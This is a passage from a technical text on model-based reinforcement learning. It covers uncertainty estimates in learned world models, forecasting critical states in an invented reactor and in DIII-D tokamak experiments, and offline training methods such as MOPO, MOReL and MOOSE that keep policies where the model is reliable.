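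The clearest experimental evidence concerns models that work in a *latent space*. Such a model compresses a camera image into a short list of numbers and predicts how those numbers will change, without predicting the image or the physical state directly. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) studied the latent model behind Dreamer, a well-known family of learning programs. The study used four simulated tasks, in which a program learns to swing up a pole or make a simple body run or hop, and trained the model five times on each. A separate ensemble of five networks estimated the epistemic uncertainty of each step in latent space.

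For each trained model, they chose ten familiar starting states, where the ensemble agreed most, and ten unfamiliar ones, where it agreed least. They used the model to simulate 50 steps from each state, ten times, then played the same actions in the real simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the true ones. The error grew over the simulation from both kinds of start, but the uncertainty did not grow with it. It stayed low throughout from familiar starts, and from unfamiliar starts it began high but quickly fell to the familiar level, even though the predictions were getting worse.

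As an explanation, Berger and colleagues propose that the rollouts drift towards parts of the latent space with plenty of training data. The networks agree again there because they are predicting familiar situations, even though the real system is in a different state. In the reactor, this would be a simulation that starts at 110 °C and slides back to 97 °C within a few steps while the real vessel heats up. The networks would agree more closely as the simulated temperature fell.

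In both versions of the model, these rollouts also systematically predicted higher rewards than the same actions earned in the simulator. In these tasks, the familiar regions seem to be the ones where a trained policy does well, so rollouts that drift into them predict high rewards. A policy trained on such rollouts would learn from errors that make its actions look better than they are.

Berger and colleagues call their pictures of the drift observations, not definitive findings. They also had to train an extra decoder to recover body positions from the latent state, and its accuracy was limited. On one task, they compared this model with a probabilistic ensemble that predicts physical states directly. The ensemble's rollout from an unfamiliar start became unstable, but its uncertainty stayed high. This failure is much better because a monitor can detect it. Most process plants measure temperatures,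 pressures and flows directly and can use such an ensemble. The warning about drift applies more strongly to a furnace monitored by camera, or to any model that compresses a long sensor history into a few learned numbers.

A separate study, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), supports part of this account. Disagreement ranked prediction errors fairly well in situations that the task policy tends to produce, with a rank correlation of 0.678. In situations that arose from random behaviour, which were further from the data and where an operator would most want a warning, the correlation was only 0.027, though the paper treats that result as inconclusive. Predictions again moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, but the full pattern specified in advance did not appear.

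The remedies are at an early stage. Berger and colleagues suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone cannot solve the problem, because it stems from how the latent model represents the world. They suggest restructuring the latent space or changing how the model learns it, but test neither. *The Intervention Gap* takes a simpler approach and combines disagreement with a separate score for how well the training data support the situation. Within the family of models it tested, the equally weighted combination ranked errors better than disagreement alone, though the paper states that this does not calibrate the uncertainty. For the reactor, an engineer could also compare the networks' predictions with the heat balance, which does not depend on the records from 90 to 100 °C and would contradict all five networks at 115 °C.

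New measurements also help. When Berger and colleagues used new observations to correct the latent state at every step, predictions that started from familiar states stayed accurate, those that started from unfamiliar states recovered, and the inflated rewards disappeared. A controller that measures temperature every minute gets this correction automatically, but only for its prediction of the next minute. To predict a runaway ten minutes ahead, it has to simulate ten steps without new measurements.

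## How can a critical state be predicted before it arrives?

To warn of a critical state, the controller must reduce its simulation of the reactor's next ten minutes to a number that can trigger a response. Prediction errors grow with each simulated step, and some ways of combining the networks' predictions remove the disagreement that should trigger the warning.

### From a forecast to a warning

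The usual method is to count. Starting from the present state, a program simulates $N$ rollouts of $H$ steps under the policy in charge, and finds the share in which the temperature $T$ passes the limit at any point:

$$\hat P = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\max_{t \le H} T^{(i)}_t > 112\right].$$

The limit is 112 °C, the temperature above which the vessel cannot recover, rather than the trip temperature of 120 °C. The formula uses each rollout's highest temperature because the model may wrongly predict that a vessel beyond recovery will cool down again.

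The first step of such a forecast at 108 °C can be worked out by hand. The five networks' predictions average 110 °C, so a controller that looked only at the mean would see no reason to act. Frauenknecht and colleagues write the ensemble's forecast as a mixture, the equally weighted average of the networks' bell curves. The chance of passing 112 °C is then the average of five separate chances:

$$P(T > 112) = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\left[1 - \Phi\left(\frac{112-\mu_m}{0.5}\right)\right],$$

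where $\mu_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, 0.5 °C is its standard deviation and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $z$.

| Network's prediction (°C) | 106 | 108 | 110 | 112 | 114 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations to the limit | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Chance of passing 112 °C | 0 | 0 | 0.00003 | 0.5 | 0.99997 |

The chances add up to 1.5, and a fifth of that is 30%.

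The reactor gains at most 4 °C in a minute, so from 108 °C the true chance of passing 112 °C within the minute is close to zero, not 30%. The 30% comes almost entirely from model uncertainty. The alarm is still useful because the vessel is at the edge of the critical range, where the model has no training data.

With 1,000 rollouts, an estimated risk of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, which is good enough. Estimating rare risks takes far more rollouts. If the true risk is one in 10,000, a set of 1,000 rollouts will contain no crossing about nine times in ten. Seeing no crossing in 1,000 rollouts rules out only risks above roughly 0.3%, with 95% confidence and assuming the model is correct.

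### Warning time

The warning time is the time from the alarm to the moment the plant passes beyond recovery. It must exceed the total time needed to take the measurement, compute the forecast, decide, move the actuator and wait for the process to respond. If the reactor can't recover above 112 °C and keeps warming at 2 °C a minute, the rate in the mean forecast, an alarm at 108 °C leaves two minutes. That is enough time for a motorised valve to open if it takes 20 seconds, but an operator who needs six minutes would need the alarm at 100 °C.

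Model rollouts under the current policy predict whether the plant is heading for a critical state. A second set, under full cooling, predicts whether the plant can still avoid it. The deadline for acting is the last moment at which starting full cooling still keeps the predicted temperature below 112 °C. A longer horizon gives earlier alarms, but the forecast then depends on more steps that have not been corrected by measurements.

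### How errors accumulate

Suppose each prediction is 0.2 °C too low, and the plant multiplies any deviation by a factor $a$ from one minute to the next. After $H$ steps the error is

$$0.2\,(1 + a + a^2 + \dots + a^{H-1}).$$

In a well-controlled region, deviations shrink over time, and with $a = 0.8$ the error after ten minutes is 0.9 °C. With $a = 1$ it is 2 °C, and with $a = 1.2$, as in a reaction accelerated by its own heat, it is 5.2 °C. Forecasts therefore lose accuracy fastest in unstable conditions, where warnings matter most. Actual errors are usually larger, because a wrong predicted state can lead the rollout into regions with no recorded data, where each new prediction is less accurate.

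In 2024, Frauenknecht and colleagues proved a bound on how far this can mislead a policy. Its return in reality is at least its return in the model minus

$$C = 2 r_{\max}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\sum_{\tau=0}^{t}\Delta,$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $T$ here is the last step of the rollout and $\Delta$ is the worst one-step mismatch inside the certain set. The mismatch is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the plant give to the same event. The inner sum gains one more $\Delta$ at every step. Without discounting, ten steps contribute 55 of these terms and a hundred steps contribute 5,050.

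By the same reasoning, the predicted probability of any event within $H$ steps can be wrong by up to $H\Delta$, as long as the simulated and the real plant both stay in the certain set. If $\Delta$ is 1%, a ten-minute forecast may be off by ten percentage points. An error that size hardly matters for an alarm set to trigger at 30%, but it makes the forecast useless for a hazard with a probability of one in a thousand. Nobody can measure $\Delta$ directly, because the plant's true probabilities are unknown.

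### Trajectory sampling and Infoprop

The standard way to run an ensemble forward is *trajectory sampling*. At each step, the program picks one network at random, draws the next state from that network's bell curve and continues from there. In *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues (2025) object that picking networks at random adds scatter that the real system does not have. Over many steps, the simulated states spread much too widely and can harm a policy trained on them.

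Their alternative, *Infoprop*, begins by fusing the predictions. For a single variable such as temperature, the fused variance and mean are

$$\bar\sigma^2 = \left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{1}{\sigma_m^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\sigma^2\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \frac{\mu_m}{\sigma_m^2},$$

so networks that predict less noise count for more. In the reactor all five predict the same noise, and the fused mean is the ordinary average. The fused variance represents the aleatoric part, and $\sigma_\Delta^2$, the variance of the networks' means, is again the epistemic part.

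Next, the program draws a state $\hat s$ exactly as trajectory sampling would, but treats it as a noisy message about what the real plant would have done. It keeps only the fraction

$$K = \frac{\bar\sigma^2}{\bar\sigma^2 + \sigma_\Delta^2}$$

of the distance between $\hat s$ and the fused mean, and draws the next state from a bell curve with mean $\bar\mu + K(\hat s - \bar\mu)$ and variance $(1-K)\bar\sigma^2$. Near 97 °C, a draw of 97.6 °C becomes 97.56 °C, almost unchanged. At 108 °C, a draw of 114.2 °C becomes 110.1 °C, because nearly all of its distance from the mean comes from disagreement between the networks.

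The width of this last bell curve shows how much information about the real plant has been lost. Infoprop measures this loss as entropy, in bits, and adds up the entropies along the rollout. With a perfect model, the total would be zero. The table assumes that temperatures are rounded to 0.1 °C. At that resolution, the process noise itself has an entropy of 4.37 bits.

| | Near 97 °C | At 108 °C |
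|---|---|---|
| Fused mean (°C) | 97.1 | 110 |
| Aleatoric variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Epistemic variance | 0.02 | 8 |
| Fraction kept, $K$ | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| Variance of the last bell curve | 0.019 | 0.242 |
| Information lost in the step (bits) | 2.49 | 4.35 |

Two thresholds end a rollout. The first stops it when a single step loses more information than 99% of the steps in the recorded data. The second limits the total loss over the rollout, and Frauenknecht and colleagues set it at 100 times the loss of a very precise step (the 1st percentile of the recorded data). If the 99th and 1st percentiles were 3 bits and 2 bits in the reactor, the limit on total loss would be 200 bits. A rollout near 97 °C would then last about 80 minutes, while one that reached 108 °C would stop immediately.

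Frauenknecht and colleagues tested Infoprop on simulated robots. On a one-legged hopper, an earlier method's 11-step rollouts scattered widely, while Infoprop's stayed close to the true distribution for up to 100 steps. Policies trained with Infoprop matched or beat those from the group's previous method on several tasks. Learning was unstable on the humanoid, the most complex robot, which they attribute mainly to the policy learner and not to the quality of the rollouts. Infoprop also assumes negligible bias inside the certain set, so a rollout continues when all the networks share an error.

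Infoprop has a further drawback for warnings because it was built to produce good training data. At 108 °C, its fused forecast has a mean of 110 °C and a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, which puts the chance of passing 112 °C at 0.003%, compared with 30% for the mixture. Fusing has removed the epistemic uncertainty that produced the alarm, so a program that only counted crossings would not issue a warning.

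The remedy is to count the rollouts that stop early as well. Frauenknecht and colleagues do this in their 2026 position paper when they use Infoprop to look for long-term dangers, by counting departure from the certain set as a failure. For example, suppose a plant has a few hot excursions in its records, and that 20 of 1,000 rollouts reach the limit, 600 stop for lack of information and 380 finish safely. The model's estimate of the risk is then between 2% and 62%, and reporting only the 2% would be misleading.

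Counting early stops as failures causes false alarms. The single-step threshold is set so that about 1% of familiar steps exceed it. If these steps occurred independently, around 10% of ten-step rollouts would stop early in normal operation. An alarm should therefore trigger only when the share of rollouts that stop early exceeds that rate.

### Eleven minutes on a small robot

The best demonstration of Infoprop on hardware is *Learning to Race in Minutes* (Subhasish, Hose and Trimpe, 2026), which trained the Mini Wheelbot, a small robot that balances on one wheel, to drive round a fixed track as fast as possible. The policy commanded the motor torques directly, and training used no physics simulator. The first data came from one minute of driving with a joystick and an existing controller. After that, the robot drove under its latest policy while a computing cluster retrained the ensemble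 on the new data and improved the policy in rollouts simulated with the ensemble.

The robot completed its first lap after six minutes of real driving and reached its best performance after 11 minutes. By then it averaged 0.5 m/s, compared with 0.15 m/s for the existing controller, and had learned to take fast corners with a controlled slip that is hard to model from physics. The comparison somewhat overstates the policy's advantage, because the existing controller was not designed for racing. The result is still good evidence that a learned model can support long rollouts of a fast, unstable machine.

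The experiment by Subhasish and colleagues provides little evidence about rare events. They describe a single training run on one track and report neither how many crashes occurred nor whether the model predicted them. Falling over is also a common danger for a robot that is learning to balance, so the records soon contain examples. These are easy to collect because the robot can stand up again from any position, according to *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025). Engineers cannot collect examples of reactor runaways this way, and an 11-minute record has only about one chance in 4,000 of containing an event that happens once a month.

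### Forecasting an instability in a tokamak

A tokamak uses magnetic fields to confine hot plasma in a ring, and raising the pressure improves the fusion output. Too much pressure can cause a *tearing instability*, in which the field lines break and reconnect. The plasma then loses energy and may collapse within a fraction of a second. This collapse, called a disruption, can damage the machine. In some operating conditions the energy loss is irreversible once the instability appears, so the controller has to prevent the instability.

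Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, did this on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. They trained a neural network on past experiments to predict the plasma pressure and the likelihood of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. This network then served as the training environment for a policy that set the heating power and one feature of the plasma's shape. With $\beta$ for the predicted pressure (suitably normalised), $\ell$ for the predicted likelihood and $k$ for a chosen threshold, the reward was

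$$R = \begin{cases} \beta & \text{if } \ell < k,\\ k - \ell & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Each training example started from a recorded plasma state and covered one action and one prediction, so errors could not build up over a rollout. The paper describes four discharges under the learned policy and, for comparison, two under conventional control.

| Discharge | Control | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
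| 193266 | conventional, low pressure | stable |
| 193273 | conventional, higher pressure | instability at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| 193277 | learned, $k = 0.2$ | instability at 5.5 s, disruption |
| 193280 | learned, $k = 0.5$ | stable to the planned end |
| 193281 | learned, $k = 0.7$ | stable to the planned end |
| 193282 | learned, with extra radio heating | lost control of the plasma current at 3.1 s, later disruption |

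Two of the four discharges disrupted, including the one with the most cautious threshold. In that discharge, the model could forecast the instability 300 milliseconds before the disruption, and the policy responded with a command to reduce heating. But the heating was already at a minimum that the operators had set for another reason, and training had not taken this minimum into account. The policy therefore had no action left to take, even though the forecast came in time. Anyone calculating a warning time should also check how far the actuators can still be adjusted when the warning comes.

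The 300-millisecond figure and the 200-millisecond figure for discharge 193273 both come from analysis after the experiment. Seo and colleagues also report that the policy lowered the likelihood of tearing in 98.6% of unstable cases among 1,000 samples from past experiments. The predictive model itself supplied the plasma's response in that test, so the result shows that training worked but does not show that the forecasts are right. Four discharges are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that a learned forecast can guide a real machine close to its limit. Two of them lasted to the end under conditions in which the conventionally controlled discharge at higher pressure had disrupted.

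Later work on DIII-D aimed at longer warnings. In *Interpreting AI for Fusion*, Farre-Kaga, Rothstein and colleagues (2025) trained a survival model, a type of model that medical researchers use to estimate how long patients will live. It gives the probability of tearing within a time the user chooses. They trained it on 6,050 discharges, 1,476 of which had the instability. When the probability rose, a simple rule redirected a microwave beam in the plasma, which takes about 200 milliseconds to have an effect. The warning typically came about 1,000 milliseconds ahead, counting only the instabilities the model caught.

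In a dedicated experiment, the model predicted nine of 11 discharges correctly. Three discharges with the rule switched on stayed free of tearing under conditions that had produced it before. In the uncontrolled reference discharge, the warning came 400 to 500 milliseconds before tearing. *A general extractor for coherent patterns across time-frequency measurements* (2026) reports activity in a different set of signals 700 milliseconds before tearing in the same discharge. This suggests that additional sensors could lengthen the warning, but the evidence comes from a single discharge.

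Computing takes up almost none of this time, so a faster computer would barely help. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tearing model runs in 0.6 milliseconds, while new temperature and density profiles arrive every 20 milliseconds and the mirror that steers the beam needs about 100. With a forecast, the countermeasure doesn't have to run continuously. A conference abstract, *Preemptive ECCD stabilization of NTMs through machine learning on DIII-D*, notes that continuous prevention works on current machines but uses more heating power than necessary.

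### Uncertainty and accidents in a simulated warehouse

The tokamak models predicted a known kind of failure from many past examples. Where no examples exist, the unfamiliarity of a situation may have to serve as the warning. In a 2023 workshop paper, *Towards Safety Assurance of Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Schmoeller Roza, Hadwiger and colleagues looked at whether unfamiliarity coincides with accidents.

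A vehicle learned to use camera images to carry goods through a simulated warehouse with blue and dark red obstacles. Its policy was model-free, so there were no dynamics-model predictions to compare for disagreement. Instead, a separate network learned to compress and reconstruct 20,000 images from the same warehouse, and images that fitted this network poorly received high uncertainty scores. The vehicle then drove about 70 episodes among green obstacles of new shapes.

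Some crashes had high uncertainty scores, but very few episodes without a crash did. In the familiar warehouse, scores were low throughout. But some crashes among the new obstacles also had low scores. The paper suggests that the detector may have missed a new obstacle, the policy may have been poorly trained, or the vehicle may have hit a wall. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

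Schmoeller Roza and colleagues also didn't measure warning time, because they scored only the final state of each episode. A high score at the moment of impact comes too late for braking. To show that the method predicts accidents, they would have to score every frame and measure how many seconds before each crash the score first rose, and how often it rose without a crash following.

### Dangers that give no warning

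A forecast can use only what the sensors measure. Suppose the reactor's cooling jacket was badly fouled on one recorded day in a hundred, and nothing in the readings distinguished those days. A well-calibrated model would put the risk near 1% every day, far too low on the fouled days and too high on the others. A history of readings helps if the fault changes the readings over time, for example if each opening of the valve cools the vessel a little less than it used to.

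Sometimes a relevant sensor exists, but the model does not use its data. Both wrong predictions by Farre-Kaga and colleagues were for discharges in which another magnetic disturbance triggered the tearing. Magnetic sensors could have revealed that disturbance, but the group excluded their signals from the model's inputs because it had used them to label the training data.

A broken sensor is harder to detect. The DIII-D software's checks include whether a temperature is positive and whether the latest reading is too old. A thermometer that kept reporting 97 °C while the vessel heated up would pass both. When the software does find an error, the controller that depends on the faulty input sends no command, though Rothstein and colleagues concede that doing nothing can be more dangerous than taking a bad action.

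Some failures are too abrupt for any forecast. Rothstein and colleagues consider their system unsuitable for plasma movements that develop in under a millisecond. In discharge 193282, a slower example, current control was suddenly lost for reasons unrelated to the learned policy. The policy then brought the tearing likelihood back down, but the plasma still disrupted for lack of current.

Simulating sudden faults at their natural rate is wasteful. If the reactor's coolant pump fails once in ten years, only about one ten-minute rollout in 500,000 would contain a failure. It makes more sense to start the rollouts with the pump already stopped and calculate how many minutes remain before the critical state. The learned model was trained without records of a stopped pump, so this calculation needs the heat balance. If the remaining time is shorter than the time needed to act, the safety instrumented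 system must handle the fault without a warning.

Other hazards are missing from both the data and the model. Suppose a contaminated feed causes a side reaction that releases gas. If the networks predict only temperature, differences between their predictions cannot reveal a rise in pressure, and a thousand rollouts may all look safe. The image network in the warehouse had a similar gap. It never learned to reproduce the floor fully, and its makers point out that oil or large cracks there could matter. Someone who knows the process has to think of such a hazard first. An engineer can then add a sensor and a term to the model for it, or fit a relief valve that works without prediction.

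## How is a policy trained to stay where its model is reliable?

Training a policy in a model is far more sensitive to the model's errors than forecasting with it, because a forecast simulates one policy, while training compares thousands and keeps those with the highest predicted return. In the invented reactor, all five networks wrongly predict that full cooling still works at 115 °C. A forecast of normal operation may never come near that temperature, but if a hotter reaction earns more reward, training is likely to favor policies that reach it.

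### Why training finds the model's errors

Let $J(\pi)$ be the return of a policy $\pi$ on the real plant and $\hat J(\pi)$ its return in the model. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, start from an exact formula for the gap:

$$\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t G(s_t,a_t)\Big], \qquad G(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim\hat p}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}[V(s')].$$

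The states and actions in the sum come from rollouts in the model, and $V(s')$ is the return the policy would get on the real plant from state $s'$ onwards. $G$ is therefore the amount by which the model overestimates the result of one step. If the model predicts a state with a value of 50 and the plant reaches one with a value of 20, $G$ is 30.

The formula comes from considering a run that follows the model for the first $k$ steps and the plant after that. Its return is $J$ when $k = 0$ and approaches $\hat J$ as $k$ grows. Raising $k$ by one changes a single transition, which adds $\gamma^{k+1}$ times the expected $G$ at that step. These changes sum to the gap $\hat J - J$.

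Training raises $\hat J$, which equals $J$ plus the accumulated overestimates, so a policy can score well by visiting the states that the model overrates most and avoiding those it underrates. Even if the model's errors are evenly balanced overall, the errors in the states the policy visits can be almost all optimistic.

For example, suppose a program compares 90 policies that stay within the reactor's records with 10 that run hotter, and picks the one with the highest estimated return. The familiar policies all have a real return of 10, and the model's estimates of them have a standard error of 0.1. The hot policies all have a real return of 8, and the estimates of them have a standard error of 2. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves centred on zero, the highest estimate is typically about 10.2 among the familiar policies and 11.1 among the hot ones. The program picks a hot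 policy about three times in four.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, observed the effect on simulated robots. They trained policies in a learned model without safeguards and regularly tested them in the true simulator. The policies did well at first, often matching the best model-free methods of the time. On three of the four robots, though, performance could fall quickly after a few hundred rounds of training, while the program was still optimising the predicted return. Stopping early would have helped, but an engineer with only old records can't see the real return and so doesn't know when to stop.

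### Subtracting a penalty from the reward

Nobody can compute $G$, because it depends on the plant's true response. It is possible to bound it. If rewards lie between 0 and $r_{\max}$, no state is worth more than $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, and $|G|$ is at most that value times the mismatch between the model's and the plant's probabilities. Suppose a function $u(s,a)$ is never smaller than the mismatch. Then

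$$J(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda u(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma\, r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The real return is at least the model's return minus an error term that weights each error by how often the policy encounters it. This lower bound can be computed from rollouts alone, so MOPO (model-based offline policy optimisation) replaces the reward with $\tilde r = r - \lambda u$ and trains the policy in the usual way. The bound of Frauenknecht and colleagues has the same form but uses the worst mismatch anywhere in the certain set.

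Yu and colleagues prove that, with perfect optimisation, the resulting policy's return on the real plant is at least that of any other policy $\pi$ minus $2\lambda$ times the total discounted $u$ along $\pi$'s rollouts. This total should be small for the policy that produced the records, because the model learned from that policy's data. The new policy should therefore perform at most slightly worse than the old one.

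The assurance depends on $\lambda$ and $u$, which are both hard to get right. With a maximum reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.99$, the formula gives $\lambda = 99$, so a mismatch of 1% subtracts 0.99 from the reward, nearly cancelling the maximum. Engineers choose $\lambda$ by hand instead. No one has a $u$ that is sure to exceed the error, either. Yu and colleagues use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts, and acknowledge that this has no theoretical guarantee.

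That choice would fail on the invented reactor because all five networks predict the same noise near 97 °C and at 108 °C, although their mean predictions differ much more at 108 °C. Suppose the hotter reaction earns a reward of 1.3 per minute instead of 1.0, and $\lambda$ is 0.2.

| | Near 97 °C | At 108 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per minute | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Largest predicted noise (°C) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
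| Reward after a penalty on noise | 0.90 | 1.20 |
| Spread of the networks' means (°C) | 0.14 | 2.83 |
| Reward after a penalty on spread | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The hot state remains more attractive under the penalty on predicted noise, but becomes less attractive under the penalty on disagreement. Networks may predict more noise where they have no records, in which case the original noise penalty works, but their training does not ensure this. Later work has moved towards penalising disagreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this as the typical penalty in methods of this type, and *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes training policies for real robots with a penalty on epistemic uncertainty.

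### Ending the rollout

MOReL (model-based offline reinforcement learning) handles doubtful steps more severely. It adds an artificial state called HALT to the model. If the program cannot vouch for the model's accuracy at a given state and action, the rollout moves to HALT and stays there, and the policy receives a reward of $-\kappa$ at every later step:

$$\hat p_{\text{pess}}(\cdot \mid s,a) = \begin{cases}\text{HALT} & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ is unknown or } s = \text{HALT},\\ \hat p(\cdot \mid s,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

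In the practical version, a state-action pair counts as unknown if any two networks' mean predictions differ by more than a threshold. The largest such difference is 0.4 °C near 97 °C and 8 °C at 108 °C, so a threshold of 1 °C separates the two cases. With $\kappa = 1.3$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, entering HALT gives a total discounted reward of about −130, whereas staying near 97 °C forever gives about 100.

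A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty on uncertainty. If $\lambda$ were 0.1 in the table above, a minute at 108 °C would earn a reward of 0.30 and a penalty of only 0.28. Yu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states. That may be right for a walking robot, but in the reactor a few risky steps can make recovery impossible, so a state with no way out represents a runaway better than a penalty does. The hard threshold also has a weakness, because it applies no penalty to a disagreement of 0.99 °C.

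Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in this pessimistic model cannot exceed its real return by much. Apart from a term for errors in the starting states, the excess is at most

$$\frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward in absolute value and $\alpha$ is the largest mismatch among the known states and actions. With $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, a mismatch of one in a thousand already allows an excess of about 20, when the highest possible return is 100. The experiments looked better than this worst case. On the simulated robots, the pessimistic return closely followed the real one during training and never substantially exceeded it.

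Recent methods still use an absorbing state. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends rollouts there with a reward of zero instead of MOReL's large negative reward. Anyone using this in a plant should check the sign of the ordinary rewards. If the reward is a negated cost, every normal step has a negative reward, and the policy could gain by leaving the known region on purpose.

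### Staying close to past behaviour

Neither a penalty nor a threshold on disagreement will help if all the networks share an error. *Overcoming Model Bias for Robust Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2020) presents MOOSE, a method developed at Siemens that avoids this problem by penalising a policy for entering situations unlike those in the records, instead of using model uncertainty in the penalty.

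MOOSE trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input like the one in the simulated warehouse, on the recorded pairs of state and action. The reconstruction error serves as a measure of strangeness. The program adds these errors up over each rollout to get a total $P$ and minimises

$$L = -\lambda\,\mathbb{E}[R] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}[P],$$

where $R$ is the return in the model and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 1$ the policy ignores the records, and with $\lambda = 0$ it only tries to stay near them. MOOSE also shifts the estimate of $R$ towards the ensemble member that predicts the lowest return.

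This differs from imitating the old controller. If operators sometimes opened the valve to 30% at 97 °C and sometimes to 50%, both settings are in the training data, and the policy may always choose the better one. At 115 °C with the valve fully open, the five networks make similar wrong predictions, but the autoencoder wasn't trained on any such pair and should reconstruct it poorly. That is an important advantage for a plant whose records come from one operating range, but it isn't assured, because the warehouse network gave some crashes low scores.

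Swazinna and colleagues assume that the model's errors shrink as the records become denser. The canoe on the river is a counterexample, because the model was most uncertain beside the waterfall rather than where records were scarcest.

Published scores are of limited use for comparing the three methods today. Kidambi and colleagues report averages of 64 for MOReL and 37 for MOPO over 12 sets of robot data, on a scale where 100 represents an expert, but those figures date from 2020 and the simulated robots have no process noise. For a one-legged hopper with many expert demonstrations in its records, Yu and colleagues report a score of 24 for MOPO and 112 for simple imitation of the records. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) likewise finds that MOPO often fails to recover expert performance that the data contain. For industrial use, *Comparing Model-free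 and Model-based Algorithms for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) favours methods like MOOSE, on the grounds that they can work with a limited planning horizon and make better use of scarce data.

### The Industrial Benchmark

Several of these methods were tested on Siemens's Industrial Benchmark, which has difficulties that robot simulators lack. The controller adjusts three settings, each on a scale from 0 to 100. In one step it can change velocity by at most 1, gain by at most 10 and shift by at most about 5.75. A setpoint $p$, which the controller cannot influence, represents something like the demand on a power plant. The reward is $-c - 3f$, where $c$ is consumption and $f$ is fatigue, or wear.

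The two costs pull in opposite directions. With velocity $v$ and gain $g$, Hein and colleagues define the operating cost and the basic fatigue as

$$\theta = \exp\left(\frac{2p + 4v + 2.5g}{100}\right), \qquad f^b = \max\left(0,\ \frac{30000}{5v+100} - 0.01g^2\right).$$

With the setpoint and gain at 50, raising velocity from 50 to 100 cuts basic fatigue from 61 to 25 but increases the operating cost from 70 to 518. This increase appears in the consumption reading only between five and nine steps later, mixed with the costs of neighbouring steps and with noise that grows with consumption. The shift setting adds a further difficulty because the best policy keeps moving it back and forth instead of settling at one operating point.

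### Separate weights for ignorance and noise

The methods so far deal with ignorance of the plant. Operators may also dislike noise that the model knows perfectly well. Depeweg and colleagues give the two their own weights. Let $c_t$ be the cost at step $t$, $C$ the total cost over $T$ steps and $W$ one of the models that fit the records. The program minimises

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{\beta_e^2\,\operatorname{Var}_W\big(\mathbb{E}[c_t\mid W]\big) + \beta_a^2\,\mathbb{E}_W\big[\operatorname{Var}(c_t\mid W)\big]}.$$

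The weight $\beta_e$ applies to epistemic risk and $\beta_a$ to aleatoric risk. In the Industrial Benchmark, the program estimated both risks by drawing 50 models, simulating 25 rollouts with each and splitting the variance of the costs the same way as the variance of a prediction. Adding up the risk of each step is stricter than measuring the risk of the total cost, because a high cost at one step can cancel a low one at another in the total.

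The weights can determine which policy has the lower, and therefore better, score. Suppose a familiar but noisy policy has a one-step cost of 10, an epistemic standard deviation of 1 and an aleatoric standard deviation of 4. An unfamiliar but less noisy policy has a cost of 9, an epistemic standard deviation of 4 and an aleatoric standard deviation of 1. With both weights at 1, the scores are 14.1 and 13.1, which favors the unfamiliar policy. Setting $\beta_a = 0$ changes the scores to 11 and 13, which favors the familiar policy. A criterion with a single weight for total risk would choose the unfamiliar policy, even though the model's predictions for it have more epistemic uncertainty.

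Epistemic risk is also directly linked to model exploitation. Depeweg and colleagues define model bias as the sum over all steps of the squared difference between the average cost on the real system and the average cost in the model. If the real plant behaves like one random draw from the candidate models, the expected bias equals the epistemic variance. Penalising that variance therefore keeps the policy where predicted and real costs should agree. The random-draw assumption fails when all the candidates share an error, as they do in the reactor at 115 °C.

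The test on the Industrial Benchmark used the 30,000 narrow records described earlier. A policy trained without any risk penalty had high model bias and high real costs, and in a sample run its real costs began to diverge from the prediction after about 20 steps. With $\beta_e = 4$ and $\beta_a = 0$, predicted and real costs were similar, and the real cost was lower than without the penalty. Raising $\beta_e$ above 4 reduced the bias further but increased the average cost. Penalising epistemic risk alone gave the best trade-off between bias and cost, and adding any weight on noise made the results worse. A simpler penalty, based on the distance to the nearest record, also reduced bias but gave a poorer trade-off.

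The other test used a modified version of HAWC2, a widely used simulator of wind-turbine dynamics. The records contained only about 5,000 transitions, from a policy that rarely deviated far from a neutral action. Policies with a substantial weight on noise, $\beta_a = 7.5$, gave the best trade-offs.

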